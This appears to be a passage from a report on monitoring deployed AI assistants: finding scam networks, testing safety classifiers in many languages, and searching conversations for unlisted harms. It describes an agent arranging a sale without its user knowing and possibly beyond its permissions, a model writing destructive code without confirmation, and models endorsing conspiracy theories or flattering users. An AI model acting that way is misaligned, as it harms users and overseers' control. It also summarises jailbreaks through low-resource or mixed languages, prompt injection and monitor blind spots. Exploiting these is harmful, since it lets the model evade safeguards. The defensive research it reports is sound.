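| Also translation at volume (50%, 1%) | 2,500 | 9,999 | 20% |
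| Also a device shared with many accounts (40%, 0.1%) | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |

Requiring all three signals excludes nearly every innocent account but misses 90% of the scam accounts. Tracing links between accounts can make up for that. If the scam accounts form 200 networks of 50, the chance that at least one account in a given network shows all three signals is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5%, and staff who find one can look for the other 49.

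Both calculations optimistically assume that the signals are independent. A customer-service centre, for example, uses templates, translates all day and shares devices. If 200 such centres have 50 accounts each, the last row gains 10,000 innocent accounts and precision drops to 9%, so someone has to read what the accounts were writing before the company bans them. A careful network may also hide the devices behind all 50 of its accounts, and the company would then miss all 50.

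### What the threat reports describe

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers two scams that very likely originated in Cambodia. In the first, a fake dating agency targeted young men in Indonesia through social media ads. A chatbot built on OpenAI's models posed as a receptionist, and people using ChatGPT then pressed the men to make larger and larger payments. The second targeted people who had already been defrauded. Its operators posed as law firms that could recover the lost money, then asked for fees in advance. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their targets.

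The dating scammers also used ChatGPT for office work, including daily reports that estimated how much more money they could get from each target. A few users identified themselves as scam workers, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" in a question about tax. Such paperwork can be more revealing than the messages sent to victims. Internal reports also helped expose a different kind of organised misuse in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it, so a classifier trained to recognise propaganda could have missed them.

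OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a Cambodian network that mixed romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams. Some users in the network kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. The person behind a scam account may therefore be a trafficking victim, and reviewers need to consider this before they close the case.

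| Operation | How the company found it | Accounts | Victims and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake dating agency (OpenAI, February) | Not stated | A "cluster" and one business customer | Perhaps hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day |
| Fake law firms (OpenAI, February) | Not stated | A "cluster" | Perhaps thousands of dollars per victim; number of victims unknown |
| Mixed scams (OpenAI, July) | Lead from WhatsApp | A "network" | Possibly hundreds of targets; total losses unknown |
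| Investment scams aimed at West Africans abroad (Meta, August) | Email addresses from the elder-fraud centre | Over 2,000 | Not stated |
| Dating apps (Anthropic, September) | Not stated | Not stated; over 4,700 AI personas | At least 25,000 people in two weeks; losses not stated |

Google has published less that fits this table. *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* (June 2026) describes police impersonators who register Google accounts in bulk, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is mainly about hacking.

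OpenAI's figures for victims and losses come largely from what the scammers typed. The company could not verify them, and workers reporting to a boss may exaggerate. The February report describes the dating scam as likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its evidence is that the scammers may have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time, and targets are not necessarily victims. The dating-app figure is firmer because Anthropic could observe the conversations, which ran to about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. At that rate, this one operation would account for about one in every 3,000 messages in the running example. The records of app stores and payment companies would show how many of the 25,000 people paid, and how much.

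### Refusing, banning and sharing

Refusal works best when a request is openly criminal. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian group that was building tools to spy on people. Claude's safeguards were less consistent when the group split the work into small tasks across several sessions. Most requests in a scam are already small and ordinary, so a model that refused them all would be useless to landlords and translators who make similar requests for legitimate reasons.

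Someone whose account is banned may carry on from another. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it says Alibaba used to copy Claude's abilities, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Banning one account immediately warns whoever runs the others, so tracing linked accounts before banning any of them makes it harder to continue elsewhere. But targets can lose money during the tracing. A company could set a time limit for tracing in advance, such as two days, and ban at once if a conversation shows that someone is about to pay.

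Scammers paste phone numbers, web addresses and bank details into their conversations with an assistant. If the assistant's company shares these details, other companies can block them. A company that keeps no queries has much less to share. Meta exchanges such information with more than 95 partners. In a joint operation in May it removed more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and Groups, while Coinbase froze over $3 million in cryptocurrency, Microsoft suspended about 20,000 accounts and Thai police arrested 63 people. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are among the companies that joined Meta in a voluntary accord against scams, which Meta (2026) announced in March.

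### People who ask whether a message is a scam

The same scam text can also come from a scammer's target, who pastes it into an assistant and asks if it is genuine. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, a newsletter from autumn 2025, put these "scam checks" at around 15 million messages a month. Jack Stubbs, an OpenAI investigator, estimated that three people use ChatGPT to protect themselves for every attempt by a scammer to misuse it.

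That ratio is loosely defined. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) gives a frequency, up to three times as often, while OpenAI's summary of a public event compares "interactions" with attempts. People, uses and interactions are different units, and OpenAI can count only the attempts it recognises. Even an accurate ratio would be a poor measure of the balance of harm, because a scammer can send one message to thousands of people.

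If the ratio holds for messages, with three from people trying to protect themselves for every one from a scammer, a classifier that perfectly recognised scam text would still have a precision of only 25% at finding scammers. The system has to distinguish users who received a scam message from users who are writing one, and a company that bans accounts for containing scam text will lock out potential victims.

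The assistant's answers need monitoring too. If half of the 15 million messages concerned real scams and the assistant called 2% of those scams safe, it would wrongly reassure people 150,000 times a month. Newcomers may be the least likely to ask about scams. In a US survey quoted in OpenAI's newsletter, 36% of all adults had used AI to help spot a scam, but only 16% of older adults had.

When users ask an assistant to check a suspicious message, their requests can also provide leads on scams. Sago, a chatbot that runs on Meta's Llama model, lets people in Southeast Asia forward suspicious messages and job offers through WhatsApp or Messenger. Its operator, Mythos Labs, regularly reports new types of scam to local authorities without identifying users, according to Meta. An assistant company could likewise report web addresses that many users ask about in the same week, then search its own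 traffic for accounts that used the assistant to write the messages.

### When the assistant can pay

Scammers can defraud people by deceiving the assistants that send email or make purchases for them. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported that Muse agreed a price for a man's Facebook Marketplace listing, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup, all without him realising that someone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Nobody was defrauded, but a criminal would want an assistant to do the same things. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that some of the world's biggest banks are warning customers to be careful with AI shopping assistants.

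A criminal could hide instructions to the assistant in an email or web page, an attack called *prompt injection*. Meta has a classifier, Intent Guard, designed to detect it. A fake invoice is harder to catch because it contains no hidden instructions, only a false claim that someone owes money. An assistant told to "pay my bills" may pay it.

Suppose that 1% of users in the running example have the assistant make one payment a day, and that one payment in 100,000 goes to a fraudster. Ten of the million daily payments would then be fraudulent. A detector that checked each payment separately, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and catch at most ten frauds. If all ten fraudulent payments went to the same new bank account, grouping payments by recipient could reveal the pattern, although a new shop with many customers in its first week would look similar.

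Staff investigating such a group need a record of what the user asked for, what the assistant read before it paid, and whether the user approved the recipient. A confirmation screen should take the recipient and amount directly from the payment system, because an assistant that has been fooled will write a misleading summary. Delaying the first payment to a recipient by a few hours would give staff time to act, but would be less convenient for users. Here the victim is a user with a reason to complain, so disputed payments are a useful measure of what the monitoring missed. However, users may not dispute a payment until they read a bank statement weeks later.

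### Do the bans show that the monitoring works?

Companies often present bans and removals as evidence of good monitoring. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Both figures count only ads that Meta caught. It would have caught 80% of all scam ads if it missed 40 million others, but only 9% if it missed 1.6 billion. The 92% would be the same in either case, and it would rise if users stopped reporting scams. Meta says that people often mistake the bait posts in gift-card fraud for ordinary junk, and that many donors to fake charities never learn that they have been cheated.

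No company publishes a total for organised misuse that includes the cases it missed, and for assistants even the number of cases caught is often unpublished. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, but gives no headline figure for scams. A count of bans would be hard to interpret anyway, since bans go up both when detection improves and when there are more scammers. A fall in complaints can also mislead. User reports about the celebrities that scammers most often impersonate fell by over 80% on Meta's platforms, but Meta also saw scammers switch to posing as local doctors and financial advisers.

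The threat reports show that the companies can investigate a network once they have found part of it, but are weaker evidence that the companies find most networks. Users who tell ChatGPT that they are scammers are easier to catch than careful ones, and OpenAI began its July investigation only after WhatsApp sent it a lead.

Staff can estimate their detection system's recall using tips from banks and other platforms, by checking how many of the scam accounts they find through those tips the system had already flagged. If tips lead to 200 scam accounts and the system had flagged 60, its recall on that group is 30%. Those accounts may not be typical, since they belong to scams that someone else noticed. As a harder test, the company can hire people to run a mock scam against invented targets without telling the monitoring team, and record how many messages the testers send before anyone stops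 them.

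## Checking safety classifiers in every language of the launch

A recall figure for a whole service is an average over languages, and the languages with the most traffic dominate it. Suppose that 90% of harmful messages are in languages where the classifier has 90% recall, and the other 10% are in languages where it has 40%. Overall recall is

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%

which looks acceptable. In the running example, 250,000 messages a day show signs of suicidal thoughts. The classifier would miss 22,500 of the 225,000 in the first group and 15,000 of the 25,000 in the second. The second group sends a tenth of these messages and supplies 40% of the misses.

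The average is also a poor guide to what needs fixing. Raising recall by one point in the first group would catch another 2,250 messages a day, as many as raising it by nine points in the second. A team judged on the average will pick whichever is easier, and could leave the second group with recall near 40% indefinitely.

### Two separate failures

In a poorly covered language, the model may answer a request it should refuse, and the classifier may then miss the exchange. If the model wrongly answers 1% of harmful requests in English and the classifier misses 10% of harmful answers, one harmful request in 1,000 gets a harmful answer that nobody detects. If the figures in another language are 5% and 60%, the rate is 30 in 1,000. These calculations assume the two failures are independent. If the same wordings defeat both systems, as Karne found in English, more harmful answers go undetected.

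The two failures also need different repairs. Only the developer can retrain the model, while a phone maker that distributes it may be able to replace the classifier. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says it is unclear whether the weaker safety seen outside English comes from the models, the classifiers around them, or both. It therefore recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. The brief covers weapons and cyberattacks, but the advice also applies to self-harm and fraud.

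### How well models refuse in other languages

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating a forbidden request into a low-resource language often got GPT-4 to answer it. MultiJail, a test set from the same period, has 315 requests in English and nine other languages. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, a review of 37 such test sets, Mustafa and Wu (2026) report that the original MultiJail tests found harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. A likely reason is that models learn many languages from the web, while companies do most of their safety training in English.

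Newer results are more mixed. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) put the MultiJail requests to 61 configurations of commercial models (each one model at one randomness setting) ten times each, collecting 1.9 million responses. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, consistent with the older work. But 22 configurations gave harmful answers most often in English. Across the Grok configurations, the rate of harmful answers was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

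Of those 22 configurations, 16 are Grok, four are DeepSeek and two are Claude. Each model has four settings, so the 20 Grok and DeepSeek configurations represent only about five models. The reversal still seems real. Grok failed to understand the request in only 2.2% of the responses checked, and after correcting for this, English was still 6 to 9 percentage points worse than any low-resource language. On a second test set, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English.

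Zhang and colleagues also found that models were less consistent in low-resource languages, refusing a request on one try and answering it on another. A single pass through a test set is therefore less reliable in these languages, where testers are also likely to have the fewest prompts. Translation errors add to the problem. Native speakers rated 945 of the translated prompts and found notable faults or worse in 11% of them. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", so a harmless answer about warming a car could have been scored as unsafe.

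*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Singapore's AI Safety Institute led with government bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada. The partners tested two open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in ten languages and had people check the results. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. Resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. But English did worse than several other languages on privacy.

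In Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points in some categories of harm. The testers ran each language only once, on models that are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to a current assistant. But given both studies, it is hard to justify using the amount of text in a language to predict whether a model will be weak in it, so a company has to test its own model in each language and for each kind of harm.

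### How well classifiers work in other languages

Classifiers can have much larger gaps between languages. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, built a test set called RabakBench from 1,341 examples in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and translated each into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Mustafa and Wu quote two of its F1 results, which combine precision and recall. WildGuard, a free classifier, scored 78.89% on Singlish and 2.32% on Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.50% on Singlish and 0.06% on Chinese.

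WildGuard's F1 of 2.32% in Tamil means a recall of only about 1%, for almost any plausible precision. Its makers would expect this, since they designed it for English. But a company that installs it for a launch in Singapore might see almost no Tamil flags on its dashboard and not realize that the classifier is failing.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on ten African languages. The tests were based on questions from 155 African professionals, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders. Language models turned these questions into safety rules and into conversations in which an assistant either followed or broke the rules. Each tested model then had to judge whether the assistant had followed them. The table gives F1 scores for some of the tested models.

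| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard (safety classifier) | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| PolyGuard (multilingual classifier) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard (multilingual classifier) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (applies any written rules) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| Llama-3.3 70B (general model) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
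| DeepSeek-3.1 (general model) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The models that did best in English lost 10 points or more when the conversation was in an African language. Eleven of the 15 models did better with the rules in English than with translated rules, and a company could easily try leaving them in English. Part of that difference may come from bad translations, although Abdullahi and colleagues discarded those with low quality scores.

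Errors also varied widely among the ten languages. When everything was translated, the error rate was 24% for Swahili and 44% for Nyanja. Guessing would give an error rate of about 50%, because each question had produced one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. The Nyanja figure comes from only 39 test conversations, too few to rank it reliably against languages with similar error rates.

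### Four remedies and how they fail

Translating every message into English would let a company keep its English classifier, but translation errors would add to the classifier's own. If translation preserves the signs of danger in 70% of harmful messages and the classifier catches 90% of those, the system catches 63% of harmful messages. Translation software may also refuse to translate harmful text, or tone it down. Mustafa and Wu describe one project in which machine translation into Bengali had an error rate of 71%. Rewriting by language models and editing by people cut this to 12%, but no company can have people edit live messages before it classifies them. Closely related languages also cause errors. In the joint test, software translating into Cantonese often produced Mandarin.

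A company can instead train one classifier on many languages. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) grouped 100 languages by how similarly an existing language model represents them, then trained a small classifier on 13 languages chosen from the groups. The larger version had average F1 scores of 83 to 86% on 11 low-resource languages outside its training data, compared with 86% in English. It might be small enough to run on a phone, which would suit a company that promises not to keep messages.

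However, those scores come from machine-translated tests, and the classifier was also trained on machine-translated examples. The larger version scored only 57% on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of natively written material, so a high score on translated tests doesn't show that a classifier will do as well on native writing. Bansal and Mishra treat the weaker result as a sign of what translated data leaves out.

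Astroware AI ran into several problems of this kind when it built the 46-language classifier described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). One translation model refused a request in Swahili, and an English-only filter let the refusal into the training data as if it were a harmless message. For Yoruba, more than 27% of one provider's output was stuck in repetitive loops. In an Amharic trial, a language model checking translations rejected 29 of 30 accurate ones, so the team switched that check off for several African languages. The finished classifier has an average F1 of about 91% across seven test sets, but that figure is not broken down by language.

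A general judge model did better than most specialised classifiers in *UbuntuGuard*, probably because it was trained on more text in more languages. In a cascade, however, the judge receives only the messages that the first classifier flags, so it cannot catch a harmful Tamil message that the classifier missed. Its verdicts can also be unreliable. Vij and colleagues found that their judge's verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the judge had passed a reply because it opened with a warning, even though harmful content followed.

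The judge that Zhang and colleagues used agreed with human raters 93 to 97% of the time on whether a reply was safe or unsafe. It was a newer model, and much of its task was to tell refusals from answers, which is easier than judging a reply that contains both a warning and bad advice. Even refusals can be hard to recognise, because models tend to avoid a direct "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where it would seem impolite. This difficulty arises in Japanese even though it has plenty of digital text, so a company shouldn't limit judge validation to low-resource languages.

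Native-speaking reviewers understand the most, but they are scarce and can read very little of the traffic. *UbuntuGuard* had one volunteer validator for each of four languages and none for the other six. Reviewers who speak the language may also come from a different place than the users. For the joint test, Canadian reviewers judged Cantonese replies to prompts that translators had written for Hong Kong, and one question about copying a poem by T. S. Eliot no longer tested anything because his copyright had expired in Canada. Mustafa and Wu describe an Arabic test set that drew on speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the speakers were from Egypt.

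The methods can make up for some of each other's faults when used together. A multilingual classifier can screen everything and a general judge can apply English rules to what it flags, while native speakers measure the error rates of both. Translation is most useful as a second detector on a sample of messages. It fails for different reasons than a multilingual classifier, so messages that only one of them flags are worth sending to reviewers.

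### Mixed languages, dialects and idioms

Many people switch between two languages in a sentence, spell a dialect as it sounds, or type Hindi in Latin letters. Of the 27 safety test sets that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, 18 didn't account for any of these habits. In one that did, mixing languages within a sentence raised the success rate of jailbreaks by 46.7% over attacks in English alone. In another, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe replies much more often in colloquial Indonesian or in regional languages such as Javanese.

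A classifier's list of supported languages can hide gaps in coverage. The instructions for HaloGuard's Hindi training data required Devanagari script and excluded Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in Latin letters. The classifier may handle Hinglish anyway, but a test set in Devanagari would not show whether it does. Software that sorts messages by language before counting them can cause a similar problem if it labels Hinglish as English, because a few thousand badly handled messages are hard to notice among millions.

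Idioms can cause errors even in standard writing. The Japanese *kietai*, literally "I want to disappear", can express a wish to die or embarrassment after a bad date. In one type of scam, the criminal courts a victim before proposing an investment. Its Chinese name refers to slaughtering pigs, which an English classifier could take for farming. Native speakers can list such phrases before a launch, but the list will go out of date as slang changes. Each phrase needs harmless examples as well as dangerous ones, or the classifier will learn to flag the phrase itself.

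HaloGuard's developers at first translated only harmful examples into other languages, so nearly all of the classifier's training text in non-Latin scripts was harmful. The classifier then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The developers fixed this by translating a matching harmless example for every harmful one.

Filters that block unusual-looking text have the same weakness. One type blocks any message to which a language model assigns a low probability, on the theory that attacks look odd. In a test that Mustafa and Wu quote, it blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9% of harmless questions in mixed languages. Its recall, the share of harmful questions it blocks, could still be very high, so a company that reports only recall could rate the filter highly in languages where it blocks most harmless questions.

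### A procedure for each language

A company can organise the work in six steps:

1. List the launch languages by expected traffic, including the scripts, dialects and mixtures that people use. Add languages outside the official launch that the model can answer in, because people will try them.
2. For each kind of harm, set a minimum recall and a maximum false-positive rate before anyone sees the results.
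3. Build a test set in each language with native speakers, including people who know the subject, such as crisis counsellors or fraud investigators.
4. Test the model, the classifier and the judge separately, and put each prompt to the model several times.
5. After launch, sample every language at its own rate, with a minimum quota for small ones.
6. Where a language misses the minimum, restrict the features that depend on that monitoring.

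The Frontier Model Forum suggests tiers for the first step, with full testing in priority languages, basic testing in others and a minimum level of safety in all the rest. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages than other tests, because someone trying to defeat the safeguards can pick any language the model understands, and machine translation makes that easy. Expected traffic is a reasonable guide to which languages people in distress will use.

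The minimum recall should not be lower for small languages just because fewer people are affected. A suicidal user is in the same danger whether the language has 50 million other users or 50,000. A company that accepts a lower minimum should at least state it for each language, so that someone has to defend it.

Test sets can be fairly small. Suppose the minimum recall is 80% and the test set has 100 real cases. If the company requires a classifier to catch at least 87 of them, a classifier with a true recall of 80% has less than a 5% chance of passing, while one with 90% passes about 88% of the time. With 30 cases, the equivalent requirement is 28, and the classifier with 90% recall would fail more often than it passed. The table applies the rule to three invented languages.

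| Language | Messages a day | Caught, out of 100 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 million | 93 | Launch |
| B | 25 million | 84 | Add more cases and test again |
| C | 2.5 million | 41 | Launch with restrictions |

The result for B is above the minimum, but a classifier with a true recall of 80% would do at least that well about one time in five.

Chua and colleagues offer a practical way to build such a set. They collected real comments from Singaporean web forums and added examples that language models had written to fool existing classifiers. A person removed any that no local would write. Six fluent speakers labelled 50 examples, and the team chose the three language models whose labels best matched theirs. Those three models then labelled everything by majority vote. Language professionals settled on 20 example translations in each language over three rounds, and the team used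 these to guide the software that translated the rest.

A company copying this should spend more on people. Fifty examples is a small number for choosing the labellers, and language models may misread the same slang that the classifier misreads. The Tamil examples were translated from Singlish, so they may miss what Tamil speakers would write to each other. One project in Mustafa and Wu's review paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt test material in 28 languages. At the top rate, 200 hours would cost $10,800 per language. A company launching to a hundred million people will probably find it harder to recruit someone fluent in Ewe and trained in suicide prevention than to pay them.

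When the classifiers miss the minimum for fraud in a language, the company can withhold payments and bulk messaging in that language. When they miss the minimum for self-harm, it can turn off memory and companion-like personalities, keep a local helpline visible, and send a larger share of conversations to the judge. Timers, weather and directions can stay available. These limits give speakers of the language a worse product, perhaps for years if nobody is responsible for lifting them, so each limit should have an owner and a date for the next test.

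### Why a 1% stage says little about a small language

In the running example, a language spoken by 0.5% of users has 500,000 speakers among them. A launch stage open to a random 1% of users includes about 5,000 of these speakers, who send 25,000 messages a day. If 0.05% of their messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, that is 12 or 13 messages a day. A classifier with 40% recall would flag about five of them.

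Reviewers could mistake five flags a day for evidence that the classifier works. To estimate its recall to within ten percentage points, they need about 100 known cases, which would take eight days to accumulate even if they found every one. To find that many without relying on the classifier, they would have to read about 200,000 messages in a language that perhaps two of them know. A failure that occurs once in a million messages would appear in this group about once every 40 days during the 1% stage, and two or three times a day after the full launch.

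Opening the assistant to 20% of the language's speakers would produce 500,000 messages a day, about 250 of them with signs of suicidal thoughts. This would give a better sample, but it would also expose 100,000 people to any existing problems. The test set therefore has to come first, and the live stage can then check whether its results hold for real users.

Once the assistant has launched in a language, staff can compare its rate of confirmed flags per 100,000 messages with the rate in similar languages. A rate ten times lower might mean that people confide less in an assistant in that language, or that the classifier misses harmful messages written in it. Checking a few hundred messages chosen by native speakers, for instance by searching for phrases on their list, would help staff tell which.

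### What companies disclose

Companies publish little about safety checks in individual languages. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in multiple languages. Other developers may have done this work without reporting it, but a phone maker choosing a model could not tell which had. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of distress among ChatGPT users also covered all users together, without separate figures for each language.

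An average over languages is of little use because it can hide a very low score in one of them. Yong and colleagues reanalysed an older comparison of models in up to ten languages. Vicuna, an early open model, averaged 69.3 for harmlessness but scored only 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had the best average, 85.6, but scored 62.6 in its worst language. PaLM-2, a Google model, averaged 82.2 but never fell below 70.1, so a buyer worried about the worst-served users would choose it over ChatGPT.

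Companies that signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments in February 2026 recognised the need to strengthen multilingual capabilities and develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultures, according to Frontier Model Forum. Developing an evaluation is a weaker promise than publishing its results or reaching a minimum score. In its own brief, the Forum asks for more, including results by language, dialect and type of harm, and separate validation of judge models in each language. A phone maker or mobile operator can require these figures in its contract rather than wait for developers to publish them.

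## Finding harms that nobody listed in advance

A classifier finds only the harms that staff thought to define, even if they have tested it in every language of the launch. OpenAI's launch tests in April 2025, for example, did not cover flattery. To find an unlisted harm, staff have to start from general signs of trouble, such as a user becoming upset halfway through a conversation.

### Starting from users' reactions

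OpenAI described a method of this kind in early 2026. It relies on the idea that people react when an answer lets them down, even if they don't complain or don't know what went wrong. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, sets out how it works:

1. Reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations and pick out those in which the user's mood gets worse. They read only the conversations of users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.
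2. Acting as judges, the models work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change. They have no list of failures to check against, and they quote evidence from the conversation.
3. Models group similar diagnoses and summarise each group, which shows which failures recur.
4. Staff can use the groups to find gaps in the company's rules, tests and research.

In one example, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant clearing a few cells or removing whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking for confirmation or making a backup. The user ran it and lost all their data. A judge that saw only the request and the code might have passed the reply, because the mistake became clear only in the user's next message.

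In another conversation, a user wanted help rewriting a message that asked someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT had earlier cautioned against asking for money but then wrote a polished version. The search picked out this conversation because the model misclassified the pleading in the message as the user's own distress. Sheahan rightly calls this a fortunate catch, because a scammer who asked calmly and liked the draft would have given no such signal.

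Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan gives the ratio but not the underlying rates. For illustration, if the mood worsens in 5% of the running example's 100 million daily conversations, and 2% of those break the rules compared with 1% of the rest, then searching the conversations that worsened would cover 100,000 of the 1.05 million that break the rules, or just under 10%. Such low recall would be poor for a classifier, but it is acceptable here because a search for new kinds of failure needs only a few examples of each kind.

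To check the method, OpenAI compared its results with what people already knew about three models. The judges found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o, which matched complaints that it was less warm, and found that it made fewer untrue statements. This is good evidence that the judges detect real patterns, but little evidence about how many unknown ones they miss. OpenAI also tested the judges on a set labelled by human experts, where GPT-5 did better than the older o3, and o3 did better than o1. The test set contained more bad behaviour than real traffic does, so the judges' precision would be lower in use.

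### Harm that pleases the user

This search can't find users who are harmed but happy about it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for those that could distort a user's beliefs or moral judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which could still mean nearly 100,000 conversations a day in the running example. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with a moderate or severe risk.

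Some users had clearly come to harm. One group had sent romantic or family messages that Claude drafted, and many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". A search for worsening moods could find them. Another group had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of this group still believed the theories, and one user thanked Claude for "saving the day", so the same search would probably miss them. Each group had only about 50 cases, but Sharma and colleagues could detect actual harm only when the user mentioned it in the same conversation.

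A company could therefore run a second search for conversations in which the user becomes unusually enthusiastic. Most would be harmless, since people are often delighted when a program finally works. The judge would have to work out what the user now believes or plans to do, and whether the assistant gave them good reason for it.

### Grouping conversations by subject

Anthropic's Clio, which Sharma and colleagues used, starts with what people talk about and needs no signal from the user's mood. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then turns each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and uses these to group the summaries. A model gives each group a title and a short description, then arranges thousands of groups under broader headings. Staff can browse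 the groups like a map and colour them by growth rate or by how often the safety classifiers flag them.

Clio put 94% of 19,476 invented conversations under the right broad heading. Real conversations are messier, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio groups rare subjects less well, which are often the ones that matter in a search for unknown harms.

Clio can also miss rare harms. In 2024, it cost about $49 to run Clio on 100,000 conversations, which is one in every thousand of the daily total in the running example. If Clio keeps only groups of at least 50 conversations, a figure that *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives as an example, a pattern must occur in about 50,000 conversations a day to show up. If 500 conversations a day were dangerous, the sample would include an average of 0.5 of them. Running Clio on all 100 million would cost about $49,000 a day at the 2024 price, and the 500 dangerous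 conversations might still go unnoticed in a group with 20,000 harmless ones.

Staff can find much rarer patterns if they first narrow the traffic to the kind of conversation they are worried about. Suppose the assistant makes payments in a million conversations a day, and 500 of those share a pattern. A sample of 100,000 payment conversations would include about 50 of the 500. Anthropic narrowed its search this way in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It ran Clio only on conversations in which Claude was operating one, and used the results to adjust its safeguards and act against abusive accounts. Staff could do this without knowing what would go wrong with the new feature, as long as they knew which feature was new.

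Clio can also reveal what a classifier misses. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for how concerning they were, then looked for groups with high scores and few classifier flags. Anthropic's classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Comparing scores with flags cannot reveal harms that both the model and the classifiers miss.

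When Clio is used for research, it discards small groups and has a model remove any group description that contains private information. Anthropic drops both protections in safety investigations, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. A company that tells users it sees "only aggregate patterns" should say whether this is also true of its safety team.

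### A weekly review on a smaller scale

People can also find new failures by regularly reading ordinary conversations. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn babies over WhatsApp in India, in English, Hindi and Assamese. The assistant went live in January 2026, and the team reviews its traffic every week.

The team first removes duplicates and sets aside greetings and acknowledgements. Reviewers sort the remaining messages by topic and by form, for example separating complete questions from fragments that make sense only with the previous message. They look for missed emergencies, unnecessary alarms, and technical faults such as wrong calculations or replies that ignore what the user said earlier. They then write down recurring patterns, with examples and suggested changes to the system. The procedure has changed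 as reviewers found new kinds of failure. Jha and colleagues do not use the review to calculate a failure rate or treat its risk labels as a clinician's judgment.

MATRI's traffic is small enough for a team to read all of it. In the randomised part of the pilot, users sent about 46,000 substantive messages over an average follow-up of 12 weeks, or fewer than 4,000 a week. In the running example, 4,000 random messages would be about one in every 900,000 sent that week. A team that can read 4,000 messages a week would learn more by reading 40 from each of 100 parts of the traffic where surprises are likely, such as a language in its first week, a new feature, or a group that has doubled in size since the last review.

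### Conversations that nobody searches

These methods work only on conversations the company can read. OpenAI's mood search leaves out users who haven't allowed it to use their data to improve models, and its deployment simulations also left out temporary chats. Anthropic's published Clio results exclude business customers and traffic through its API, the connection that lets other companies' software use a model. Anthropic does run safety searches on some API traffic, but not on the accounts of certain trusted organisations for which it has agreed to retain nothing.

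A phone maker or mobile operator may run its whole assistant through such a connection. If the contract forbids the developer from keeping messages, the developer's search will cover none of the assistant's users, and the company must search the messages itself.

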